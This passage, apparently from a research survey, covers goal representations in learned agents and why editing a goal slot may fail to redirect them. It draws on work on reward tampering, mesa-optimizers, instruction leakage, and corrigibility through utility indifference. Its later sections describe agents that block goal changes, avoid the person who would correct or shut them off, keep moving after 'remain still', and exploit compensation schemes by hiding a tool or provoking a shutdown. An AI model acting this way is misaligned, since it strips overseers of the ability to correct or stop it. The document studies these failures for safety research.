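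In practice, Park and colleagues have to learn the distances and compress them into a short vector. With one learning method, a policy given this vector averaged 41% success over 13 tasks, compared with 34% for a policy given the raw goal. The learned vectors were also more robust to random noise in the goal in three test environments. But on two puzzles that the agent saw only as images, success was zero, compared with 22% and 65% for a policy that processed the current image and the goal image together. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to encoding the goal separately from the current image.

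Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, argue that an encoding of the goal alone has a deeper problem. They call such an encoding strictly value-sufficient if the value V(s,g), which measures how far an agent in state *s* is from its goal *g*, can be computed exactly from *s* and the encoding. They assume that V(s,g) is 0 exactly when *s* is the goal. Suppose the photo at noon, g₁, and the photo at dusk, g₂, have the same vector. Then V(g₁,g₂) must equal V(g₁,g₁), which is 0, so g₁ and g₂ would have to be the same photo. A strictly value-sufficient encoding must therefore give different goals different vectors.

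1. The value depends on the goal only through the vector, so V(s,g₁) = V(s,g₂) for every state *s*.
2. Take *s* = g₁. Since V(g₁,g₁) = 0, V(g₁,g₂) is also 0.
3. A value of 0 means that the two are the same state, so g₁ = g₂, which contradicts the assumption that they are different photos.

Two different goals therefore can't share a vector, and the encoding has to preserve the light along with everything else.

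This result is compatible with Park and colleagues' theorem because the two define success differently. In the noise-invariance theorem, the agent has reached the goal when the underlying situation matches, so at noon it has already reached the goal shown in the dusk photo, and step 3 fails. Hyeon and colleagues count only the exact goal observation as success. The details a vector can leave out therefore depend on the test for success used in training. Park and colleagues' practical method uses the strict test, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned vectors leave out the lighting.

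### Two goals with one vector

Merging goals is harmful when they require different actions. Hyeon and colleagues give an example on a line, which also works on the grid. Suppose the encoder receives the robot's position as well as the goal and outputs only the distance between them. For a robot at (5,2), the goals (5,3) and (5,1) both become the number 1. That is enough for the critic, because both goals are one move away. But the policy has to choose between up and down, and the vector is the same for both.

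They therefore define a second kind of sufficiency. A representation *z* is *action-sufficient* if

I(a; g | s, z) = 0

which means that someone who knows the state and the representation would learn nothing more about the best action from the goal itself. In a small simulated world where they could compute this quantity exactly, it tracked success much better than the equivalent measure for values. A representation that kept only the direction to the goal tended to work, while one that kept only the exact value did not.

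They then trained the goal vectors of a two-level agent, in which one policy sets subgoals for another, to predict actions instead of values. This raised success from 16% to 41% on a task with three cubes and from 1% to 28% with four.

Goal vectors that are better for control can be harder for a person to interpret. When the robot is at (3,2), the best move toward any of the nine cells in the right room is to the right. An action-sufficient encoder may therefore give all nine goals the same vector there, and give them different vectors only after the robot has passed the door. Someone who inspected the vector at (3,2) could learn that the robot will move right, but not which cell it is trying to reach.

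### Random vectors that work as well as exact ones

In the maze experiments by Sakib and colleagues, even noise that reversed the order of distant goals barely changed success, although better distances should lead to better control if a policy relied on the distances in its goal vector. To measure what the noise destroyed, they recovered the distance between a state and a goal from the vector. They added the steps from each reference cell to the state and to the goal, then took the smallest sum. With the table above, the sums for a robot at (3,3) and the goal (5,3) are 4 + 6, 0 + 4 and 6 + 2. The smallest, 4, is the correct distance.

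On the large maze with the four-legged robot, the accuracy of these recovered distances had no statistically clear relation to success. The researchers then replaced the distances with a list of random numbers for each cell of the maze. Success was 31.9% with the random numbers, 30.0% with the exact distances and 32.2% with learned ones. The random numbers still identified the goal cell, which was apparently all the policy used.

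For such a policy, the goal vector works like a name. Its numbers don't describe the destination, so a person needs a list matching vectors to destinations to interpret it. Two similar vectors may send the robot to opposite ends of the maze, so a small edit to the vector may not produce a small change in destination. In a planner that minimizes distance to the vector, the same numbers would act as a location, because the geometry of the vectors defines the objective.

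Sakib and colleagues do not claim that noise has exactly zero effect, because several of their confidence intervals were wide. The result also depended on the network. When they used attention instead of the usual method to combine state and goal, in both the policy and the critic, success was 63.2% with exact distances and 36.1% with learned distances. That policy did benefit from the better vectors, but they found no sign in its attention that it was computing shortest paths.

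### Goals stored before the encoder changed

A stored vector represents particular states only under the encoder that produced it. Suppose the stored vector is (5,3), and retraining produces an encoder that counts columns from the right. The vector now represents the cell that used to be (3,3), so a planner that uses it heads for the wrong room. A fixed cost function has the same problem when the representations it scores change.

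Storing the photo and encoding it again solves part of the problem, but the new encoder may weigh the photo's contents differently. Oberweger and colleagues trained two encoders with the same architecture on the same recordings, using different methods to prevent collapse. A linear formula recovered a block's angle more accurately from the first encoder's vectors (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect) than from the second's (0.66). On the task that required getting this angle right, planners using the first encoder succeeded in 83.6% of attempts and planners using the second in 70.8%. On the cube task, planners using the second did better, 83.4% to 66.0%. Replacing one encoder with the other would change how closely the robot matches each part of the scene, even if the photo stayed the same.

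### Vectors that match no reachable state

A goal vector need not correspond to a possible situation, because the network that produces it may average several possible goals. If the target is "top row", which doesn't fix the column, a network trained to minimize squared error outputs the mean of the six cells in that row. That mean is (4,3), a cell inside the wall. Oberweger and colleagues warn that such a mean may match no output of the encoder. Giving the network the current scene helps. If the robot stays in the left room, the network has only three cells to average, and their mean is (2,3), which is one of the three.

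A planner that receives the vector (4,3) gives no warning. It settles in (3,3), (5,3) or (4,2), which all have a cost of 1. Its cost never reaches zero, but a learned system's cost seldom does, so a nonzero cost is not a clear sign of a problem.

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that use a learned generator to propose their own targets. It treats a target as a vector that stands for a set of states, with a test *h* for whether a state belongs to the set. Some targets are unreachable from any state, such as a cell inside a wall. Others were reachable earlier but no longer are. In the paper's test game, an agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can never put either down. Once it has both, any plan that passes through a state in which it has neither will fail, even though the game allows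 that state. A target that stands for several states is unreachable only if all of those states are.

Their remedy is an *evaluator*, a separate network that learns how many steps D the agent will need to reach a target *g*. It learns from each recorded step from *s* to *s′*:

D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g)

D(s′,g) is 0 if *s′* belongs to the target, and infinite if the episode ended at *s′* without success. For the target (3,3), the estimate at (3,2) settles at 1. For the target (4,3), D(s′,g) is never 0, so each update raises the estimate further. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps, and the agent rejects a target it is unlikely to reach in time.

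Hindsight relabelling only uses targets that the agent reached, so an evaluator trained on these alone has no examples of impossible targets and may accept them. Zhao and colleagues add targets from the agent's own generator and states from other episodes to the training data. They report that several kinds of agent then built fewer plans on impossible targets and performed better.

The same check could screen goals that people supply, though Zhao and colleagues designed it for goals that agents generate. A rejection would mean that the agent is unlikely to reach the goal from its current state with its current policy, though a better policy might succeed. The evaluator also can't detect when a goal is possible but isn't what the person meant.

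### Ways to inspect a goal vector

Researchers can decode a vector with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the vector. On recordings of a real robot, a probe on one of Oberweger and colleagues' encoders recovered the gripper's position to within 2.1 cm and its orientation to within 7.9 degrees. A probe on the other encoder recovered the position to within 5.5 cm but hardly anything about the orientation. A failed probe is a useful warning, because a planner can't aim for an orientation that its goal vector doesn't represent.

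A successful probe shows only which information a goal vector contains, but the policy or the cost function determines which of that information affects behavior. In the Metaworld tests, a linear probe cleanly located the object from the same features that the planner used, yet the planner ignored the object because it relied on distances between those features. In the mazes, Sakib and colleagues found that a probe predicted travel distances almost perfectly whether it was given the learned vectors, a random transformation of the goal, or the goal's two raw coordinates. Any vector that identifies the goal cell also determines its distance from every other cell, so a strong enough probe can compute the distances.

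Another way is to look at the recorded frames whose vectors are nearest to the goal vector. This works well for navigation. In the graph that Sakib and colleagues built for a medium-sized maze, practically none of a frame's ten nearest neighbours were more than one maze cell away along the maze's paths. But in a task where the robot pushes a block, links between similar frames from different recordings typically shifted the block by 22 pixels, so the nearest frames could show the block in several places without making clear which position is the goal. The frames nearest to an impossible vector also look normal. And if a policy treats vectors as names, the distance between them is meaningless, so only an exact match in the list helps.

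The third way is to give the agent the vector and watch where it goes. Only this method covers everything the system does with the vector, but it can't separate a misleading vector from an inaccurate world model or a clumsy policy. Running the planner with a perfect simulator, as in the Metaworld tests, rules out an inaccurate world model. Observers also need a way to judge success that doesn't rely on the vector, since an arm that copies the photo scores well against the vector whether or not the object has moved. They also have to vary the starting point, because a trial from (1,1) would suggest that the vector (5,3) means what the person thinks it does, even though a trial from (1,3) would leave the robot on the wrong side of the wall.

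## How a system can come to pursue something other than its stated goal

Even if a person knows exactly which cell a goal vector stands for, the robot may head for another one because some other part of it also favours certain outcomes. The third premise of the argument for goal slots, exclusivity, is that no other part does this. Policies that ignore their instruction violate the premise most plainly, but it can also fail in an agent that uses its goal slot. The competing influence can come from the world model, the critic, the network that proposes plans, or a search procedure that training has produced inside one of these modules.

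The evidence for these effects is uneven. An effect counts as *shown* here if an experiment produced it, as *plausible* if experiments support its parts but not the whole, and as *conjectural* if it rests on argument alone.

### World models that copy the instruction

A world model should predict what an action does, whatever the goal is, but some designs feed the instruction to the predictor. *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2026) tested such a model on a simulated table with four coloured shapes. Each instruction asked for one shape to be left of, right of, above or below another. The model predicted coordinates for the two shapes, from which the researchers worked out the relation.

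The predicted coordinates matched the true relation in 90% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers blanked out the instruction, the figure fell to 27%. The model was copying the answer from the instruction. When the instruction named a false relation, the coordinates matched the instruction in 94.5% of 256 cases and the scene in 2.3%.

This can give every plan the same predicted result, leaving the planner no basis for choosing between them. Suppose the robot in two rooms had a world model that copied its goal in the same way. At (3,2), with the goal (7,3), the model would predict that "right, right, right" and "left, left, right" both end at (7,3). Both plans would have a cost of 0, so the planner could pick either. On the simulated table, a planner that fed the instruction into its predictions succeeded in 3% of attempts, no better than random pushes. The same model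 reached 14% when only the cost module used the goal. A model trained without any goal input reached 30%, and a perfect simulator reached 71%.

Wang and colleagues found that copying depends on whether the instruction names what the model has to predict. In BabyAI, a simple grid game whose instructions say "on your left" or "on your right", the model followed a false instruction every time, although a model that saw only the scene was right 86% of the time. In Language-Table, a block-pushing task, the instruction names two blocks but not the direction of the push, and the model did not copy. It copied weakly when the researchers added a word for the direction. Making the action input less informative never increased copying, so the model does not copy merely because its other inputs are poor.

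These results show leakage, but only in small simulated worlds, because the researchers found no publicly released world model whose predictor takes language as input. They don't show an agent pursuing a rival goal, since a planner that cannot tell its plans apart isn't pursuing any particular goal.

A rival goal is more plausible where predictions drive the actions directly. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts video and actions together. Its input includes the task and a label for success or failure, and during execution the success label steers the actions. This is deliberate, but it means the predictor has its own criterion for success, learned from labelled recordings. If engineers added a separate cost module, editing that module would not change the learned criterion. The predicted video would also be poor evidence that a plan will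 work, because the model generates it with the outcome already labelled a success.

### Readable slots that carry hidden information

Leakage also runs the other way, when extra information enters a place meant to hold only readable content. Researchers have documented this longest in *concept bottleneck models*, which are two-stage image classifiers. The first stage scores concepts that people can name, such as "black wings", and the second predicts the label, such as a bird species, from those scores. A person can overwrite a concept score and see whether the label changes, much as they might edit a goal slot.

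Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a two-stage model on images of handwritten digits. The first stage scored each image on only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and the second stage used those scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so neither concept applied to any remaining digit and the second stage should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time, because the score for "is a four" also reflects how much a digit resembles a four, and the second stage learned to use those resemblances.

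Such leaks are easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage doesn't directly harm a model's performance. In its example, a classifier stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the information that a learned concept carries about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept carries. Leakage was higher when the list of concepts was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons), when the second stage, which predicts the label from the concepts, was too simple for the task, when training put little weight on getting the concepts right, and when the concept scores could carry more information than a yes or no. Models that pass on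 only a yes or no for each concept, and whose two stages are trained separately, leak nothing by this definition.

Yes-or-no concepts can still let through information they aren't meant to carry. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for random concepts with graded scores. The second stage can probably still separate the classes once the number of concepts grows in proportion to the length of the image encoding.

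Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that engineers shouldn't try to remove all leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With 22 concepts for classifying birds, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers beside the concepts was right 73.3% of the time and still responded to edits. That response to edits depended on training. Some leaky models hardly responded when a person corrected their concepts, until training also penalized errors made after such corrections.

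The leaky bird classifier changed its answer when someone corrected a concept, but it also relied on 500 numbers that nobody could interpret. A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts entirely and predicted the label from the image.

A goal vector can have the same problem if a network writes it, as in the two-level agents where one policy sets subgoals for another. If training adjusts both policies together, the vector can carry signals unrelated to the subgoal it is supposed to describe. Naming one of the nineteen cells takes about 4.2 bits, and a vector of several hundred numbers can hold far more. Leakage into readable slots has been shown for classifiers and is plausible for goal vectors.

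### How much of the score comes from the critic

A planner that looks *H* steps ahead often adds a critic's estimate, V, of everything that happens afterwards:

S = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(s_H)

Suppose the reward is the same number *r* at every step and the critic is accurate. The whole future is then worth r/(1−γ), and the first *H* steps are worth r(1−γᴴ)/(1−γ). The critic supplies the rest, so its share of the score is

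γᴴ

With a discount of 0.99 and a horizon of five steps, about 95% of the score (0.99^5 ≈ 0.951) comes from the critic and 5% from the rewards that the planner predicts.

| Horizon | Critic's share, γ = 0.9 | Critic's share, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 59% | 95% |
| 20 steps | 12% | 82% |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 61% |

With a discount of 0.99, the critic's share of the score stays above half until the plan reaches 69 steps. But its influence on the choice of plan depends on how much its values differ between plans. If it assigned every final state the same value, it would add the same amount to every plan and the choice would not change.

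For example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each move that ends at the goal, including moves into a wall that leave it there. Suppose also that it plans five moves from (3,2) with a discount of 0.99, and that someone has changed the goal in the reward module from (7,3) to (1,3), but the critic still gives values based on the old goal.

| Plan | Reward within five moves | Critic's part, old goal | Total | Total with an updated critic |
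|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to (1,3) and stay | 2.9 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 98.0 |
| Go through the door to (7,3) | 0 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 88.6 |

The robot goes through the door to its old goal, although the reward module holds the new one. With a horizon of nine moves, it would turn back because the rewards at (1,3) would together outweigh the old values, even though the critic's share by the formula would still be 91%.

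Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found that a critic's errors can dominate a planner's choices. When they replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tries every action in turn, performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model and left the critic as the only learned part. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, choosing moves by comparing the critic's values for every possible move worked much worse than following the trained policy with no search. They attribute this to the critic being least accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes.

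Some newer agents rely on the critic alone to rank actions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a language-model agent samples four possible actions, a world model predicts the state after each, and the agent takes the action whose predicted state the critic values most. Because the state includes the text of the goal, an edit to the goal at least reaches the critic, as it does in a goal-conditioned policy.

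Hamrick and colleagues found that a critic can override a planner that would otherwise do well. An outdated critic would plausibly pull a real agent back to its old goal, but Hamrick and colleagues never changed their agents' goals.

### Plans that the planner never considers

Many planners use a trained network, often called a *policy prior*, to propose promising plans instead of sampling them at random. The goal in the goal slot then determines only which proposal the planner chooses, and the proposals depend on the goals the network was trained on.

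Suppose a network trained for the goal (7,3) proposes the robot's plans, and in every cell near the door it gives each wrong direction a probability of 1%. Somebody then changes the goal in the cost module to (1,3). Three plans of three moves lead there from (3,2), and the network proposes each with a probability of one in a million. The cost module would score any of these plans best, but the chance that at least one appears in a batch of 300 proposals is about 0.09%. If the proposals were random, at least one would almost certainly appear.

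How much the proposals matter in practice depends on how much the search adds to them. Hamrick and colleagues measured this for MuZero on eight tasks. They switched off parts of the search and scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
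| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and when acting after training | 100% |

A trained policy that acted without any search therefore kept about nine tenths of MuZero's performance. Search after training mattered a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum, but little in most other tasks. Searching more than usual, with 625 simulations per move, gave a median score 4.7 points below the baseline.

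In most of these tasks, the policy's weights held most of what the agent needed to pursue its objective, and by the end of training the explicit search added almost nothing. Each agent had only one task, so this doesn't prove that the policy would keep the agent pursuing its old goal after the goal was changed. But Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of Ms. Pac-Man and moved them to new mazes. Search helped only slightly, and even with a perfect simulator the agents scored well below what they would have scored if trained on the new mazes. Search may likewise fail to make up for a policy trained on a different goal.

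Later results differ on how much prediction helps an agent choose its actions. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a planner that chooses among twelve candidate motions according to a language instruction. When the researchers removed the prediction step and kept the twelve candidates, success on test tasks dropped to 9%, about what a random choice would give. The candidates themselves did not favor the right motion, so the planner had to predict what each one would do to choose well. In contrast, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) concerns agents that already have a tutorial for their task, which probably makes their first proposal good enough that looking ahead adds little.

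Some developers also train the policy on the planner's choices so that it can later act alone, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* does. Like the fast policy in LeCun's design, this policy may then keep the old goal after someone edits it. Research has shown that a policy prior can largely determine an agent's actions, but its keeping an old goal is plausible rather than shown.

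### Search that training produces inside a module

Engineers write the search procedure that a planner uses. Training might also produce a search inside a learned module, with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues described this kind of system in 2019 and called it a mesa-optimizer. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly where an agent meets many different situations, and gave a simple model to explain why.

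Training has a limited amount of effort, *P*, to spend on finding good behaviour. It can spend this on ready-made responses, which it must spread over *N* different situations, or on a network that does an amount of searching, *x*, for itself in each situation. Producing such a network costs f(x). Training then favours the *x* that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

More varied situations favour more learned search. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best *x* is 2 for four situations and 10 for twenty, at which point nothing is left for ready-made responses.

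Hubinger and colleagues suggest that engineers can reduce this pressure by writing the search procedure themselves. Suppose that each of twenty situations requires 10 units of optimization. Ready-made responses supply only 100/20 = 5, so training has to produce a search. If a hand-written planner supplies another 6, the total is 11 and training no longer has to produce one. This conclusion assumes that training has little reason to exceed what the task requires, an assumption the formula does not include. Without it, the planner adds 6 to the total for every *x*, and the best *x* is still 10.

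Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, gave a second reason in an online discussion of the paper. If the search is hand-written and training supplies only the objective, engineers know where the objective is and can train it directly toward a goal they want or force it into a particular form. If the search is learned too, he asked, which weights of an enormous network represent the objective?

Another participant objected that the danger comes from a wrong objective, which hand-written search doesn't fix. Hubinger and colleagues answered that they had proposed hand-written search only to make mesa-optimizers less likely, not to align them. Mikulik also conceded that the learned objective could still be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. One example is the reward head that sends the robot to (7,1) instead of (7,3), an error that doesn't require hidden search.

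An agent with a hand-written planner may still contain learned search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines hand-written tree search with a trained network, and one participant suspected that the network already did some searching internally. A world model that has to predict people might also contain learned search, since Hubinger and colleagues speculate that predicting human decisions could require a process with motives similar to human ones. It is less clear how such a process would gain influence over the agent's actions, because training rewards it only for accurate predictions.

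This route is conjectural. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and noted that nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer that could be used to test for one. A learned system may also have no single hidden objective. One commenter on the paper expected goals and abilities to be mixed together in networks, as they seem to be in people.

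### Countermeasures and their limits

Engineers commonly keep modules separate in three ways. They can freeze a module so that its weights no longer change. They can block gradients, the signals that flow backward through a network in training and determine how each weight changes, so that errors in one module don't change another. Or they can give the goal to the cost module but not the world model, an approach called *goal-free dynamics*.

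Freezing and blocking stop training from adding new information to a module, but they don't stop a later module from using what is already there. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept stage of a digit classifier without the odd-or-even task and then froze its weights, yet the second stage still reached 69% on that task. Freezing can also preserve an error, because a frozen critic keeps its old values after somebody edits the goal. That is how the robot ended up at (7,3).

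Keeping the goal out of the dynamics model worked better against copying. Wang and colleagues trained a model whose predictor had no access to the instruction, and also trained it to locate the shapes in the current scene. Its predicted relations were right 88% of the time, with or without the instruction. However, it succeeded at the task 29% of the time, about as often as the simplest model without a goal input. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to prediction errors that build up over several steps. The gain in accuracy also disappeared when the test scenes had more or fewer look-alike shapes than the training scenes.

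The goal can also reach a predictor indirectly, for example when a language-model agent's predictor reads the whole prompt. A useful check, which also exposed the copying, is to remove the goal, then substitute a false one, and see whether the predictions change. Wang and colleagues found that the check has to use scenes like those in training, because one of their models did much worse on newly generated scenes for unrelated reasons.

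The critic and the proposals need other fixes, and these can work against each other. Engineers can give the critic the goal as an input or retrain it after each edit. They can also lengthen the planning horizon so that the critic counts for less, but longer predictions accumulate more error. To improve the proposals, they can add random plans. If 60 of the robot's 300 proposals were random, the chance that at least one proposal leads to (1,3) would rise from 0.09% to 94%. But the policy rarely takes these random plans, so the critic's values are least reliable for them, and a planner that depends on its critic may pick the wrong plan.

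None of this would remove a search that training had already produced inside a module. Freezing the module would preserve the search, and a world model without access to the goal could still contain one.

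## Whether an agent accepts a change of goal

The fourth premise of the argument for goal slots is that people can change the slot's content without resistance from the agent. This premise may be false even if the slot holds the only objective in the system, because the agent may prevent the edit or not act on the new goal.

Anyone with access to the file, formula or vector that fills a goal slot can overwrite it. Whether the agent has a reason to prevent the edit, or to make one itself, depends on how it evaluates its future. A file permission can stop an agent from editing its own slot, but an agent with a reason to protect its goal might still block the operator's edits, for example by keeping the operator from the keyboard.

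### Scoring the future by the current goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can influence the process that produces their reward. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function starts with the wrong settings, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip each setting itself by standing on a particular tile.

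An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up the rewards it will receive from whatever function is in force at each step. Its best plan is to make both rocks and diamonds pay, then collect everything. One remedy is to have the agent score the whole future with the function it has now:

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

θₖ is the function's setting at the time of the decision, and θₜ is its setting at a later step *t*. This agent gains nothing if the function later changes to return higher values, but it may have a reason to prevent changes to its current function.

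Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends pursuing goal A, over 100 steps. At step 50, a person will replace A with B, and pursuing B earns no reward under A. Blocking the replacement takes 5 steps of work.

| How the agent plans | Score for A if it allows the change | Score for A if it blocks the change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees that it will pursue B after step 50 | 50 | 95 | Blocks |
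| Plans as if it will pursue A throughout | 100 | 95 | Allows |

With the rocks and diamonds, likewise, the foreseeing agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the other passes the user and then gathers diamonds. The incentive to block weakens when the change comes late or the goals overlap. If pursuing B also earned 0.9 per step for A, the foreseeing agent would score 95 whether it blocked the change or accepted it.

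Everitt and colleagues prove that the second agent has no reason to influence its reward function, assuming that the function scores only the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if a guard opens the door only to robots whose slot holds (7,3). A robot with the goal (7,2) would then have a reason to change its slot.

Neither agent is better for every purpose. The foreseeing agent protects its goal from both accidental changes and corrections, while the other accepts an edit from anyone with access to its goal slot. It also doesn't prepare for the change, so it might start a thirty-step job at step 49, shortly before the change.

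Planners that sample action sequences resemble the second agent. They score each sequence as if they will carry out all of it, and their world model predicts the surroundings, not the goal slot. Shutdown is different because it shows up in the surroundings. If the training recordings include a person who cuts the robot's power, the world model may learn that the robot stops near that person, and the planner may then choose routes that avoid the person.

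### What training teaches about a change

A learned critic can also lead an agent to avoid goal changes. Suppose a person at (2,1) always changes the robot's goal from (7,3) to (1,3), and training keeps scoring the episode by the old goal. SARSA, a standard learning method, values a state by the action the agent actually took next. The robot turned away from (7,3) after reaching (2,1), so (2,1) gets a low value. The robot learns to start by moving up to (1,2), which avoids the person and still reaches (7,3) in eight moves.

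Q-learning uses the best available next action instead, so the value of (2,1) doesn't fall. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally behave like the foreseeing agent, while methods such as Q-learning behave like the other.

Most goal-conditioned policies are trained with a goal that stays the same throughout each episode. This training doesn't reward them for protecting the goal, but it also doesn't teach them to abandon one task and start another when the goal changes.

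In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that robot datasets can teach a policy to ignore its instruction because people record each task separately. They tested three vision-language-action models on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, interrupting each task at several points and giving the instruction for another. All three models complete over 90% of tasks when the instruction stays fixed. After a switch, average success was 25% for OpenVLA-OFT, 30% for MolmoAct and 40% for π0.5.

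### Changing the instruction during a task

*DERAIL* (2026) reports that this failure grows as the robot gets further into its first task. The researchers tested all 90 ordered pairs of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. They discarded any movements the policy had already planned for the old instruction, so leftover actions can't explain the failures. The table gives success rates on the new task for three of the five policies. Unlike the other two, LingBot-VA also predicts future video.

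| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

A second test in *DERAIL* is evidence that a robot that carries on with its old task is not resisting the change of goal. The researchers placed a simulated arm partway through one task, such as lifting the red block, and gave it only the instruction for another. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of episodes from the earliest starting states and 0.8% from the latest. The policy had never received the first instruction in these episodes, so it had no earlier goal to protect, and the gripper's position was enough to draw it into the wrong movement.

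The researchers also measured how strongly π0.5's internal activity differed between four instructions, early in the gripper's approach to a bottle and again beside it. In the language part of the network, the difference beside the bottle was still 95% as large as earlier, but in the part that generates movements it was only 16% to 19% as large. The new goal had reached the network but had little effect on the action.

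Accepting a new goal matters most when the new goal is to stop. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 recordings that paired "remain still" with no movement, then gave that instruction partway through other tasks. Over the next 100 steps, the gripper travelled 41 cm on average, and in all 50 trials it ended more than 10 cm from where it was when the instruction changed. Changing the instruction is therefore not a reliable way to stop such a robot.

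The remedy in *DERAIL* resembles the guidance method of Fang and colleagues, but it compares the new instruction with those for nearby tasks instead of with no instruction:

a = a_new + λ Σ (a_new − a_other) / d_other

Here d_other is the gripper's distance from the recorded path of the other task, so the correction is stronger when the gripper is closer to that path. In the second test, this raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% for the middle range of starting states. On a physical arm told to switch between a red and a blue block, another model, π0, went from 22 to 52 successes in 80 trials. The full method needs a list of the possible tasks and recordings of each. Late switches remain hard, and π0.5 succeeded 14.2% of the time from the latest starting states.

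Other methods change the training. Chen and colleagues generate short movements that connect a state in one task to a state in another, train a policy on them, and then retrain it on its own successful switches. This raised the success rate after a switch by about 10 percentage points in simulation. In a real kitchen, the rate was 2.2 times that of a policy trained only on human demonstrations.

To switch cleanly, a robot may also have to undo part of the old task, for example when it is holding a bowl and the new task is to turn on the stove. *SwitchVLA* (2025) presents a model that receives both the old and new instructions and tracks whether the gripper is touching something. It then chooses whether to continue, reverse its recent actions or move on to the new task.

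### Compensating the agent for a change

Today's robot policies fail to switch because they lack the skill. The planning agent that blocks the change at step 50 has a different problem, which better training data would not fix. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study it through a shutdown button. They ask for a utility function, a score that the agent maximizes, that meets five requirements:

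1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would still look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They argue that a good design would not give the agent such a reason.

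One attempt is *utility indifference*, which Armstrong (2010) introduced with the example of a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Utility indifference removes this reason by giving the agent extra utility exactly equal to what it would lose from the intervention.

Suppose the agent's score counts A before the change at step 50 and B after it, and that it can earn only 30 for B in the last 50 steps. Allowing the change gives 50 + 30 = 80, so the agent would pay 5 steps to block it and get 95. The designer adds a compensation θ, equal to the most the agent could have earned for A in the remaining time minus the most it can earn for B:

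θ = max E[U_A] − max E[U_B] = 50 − 30 = 20

| Compensation | Score with the change | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Block the change |
| 20 | 100 | Nothing, since it also gets 100 without a change |
| 40 | 120 | Bring about the change |

Only the exact amount works. At θ = 17 the agent would give up 2 steps to block the change, but not 5. Soares and colleagues prove that if the payoff for shutdown is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

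LessWrong's *utility indifference* reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein has since cast doubt on this formula, because θ subtracts the new goal's value. In the example, the agent could exploit this by hiding a tool just before the change. If its prospects for B seem to drop from 30 to 10 as a result, θ rises to 40. If it then fetches the tool and earns 30 after all, its total is 120.

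The compensation must also match the agent's predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If it doesn't, they say, designers should calculate the compensation using the agent's model. If the designers think that B is worth 30 but the agent expects 40, a compensation of 20 gives the agent a reason to bring about the change. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch among the conditions a solution must meet.

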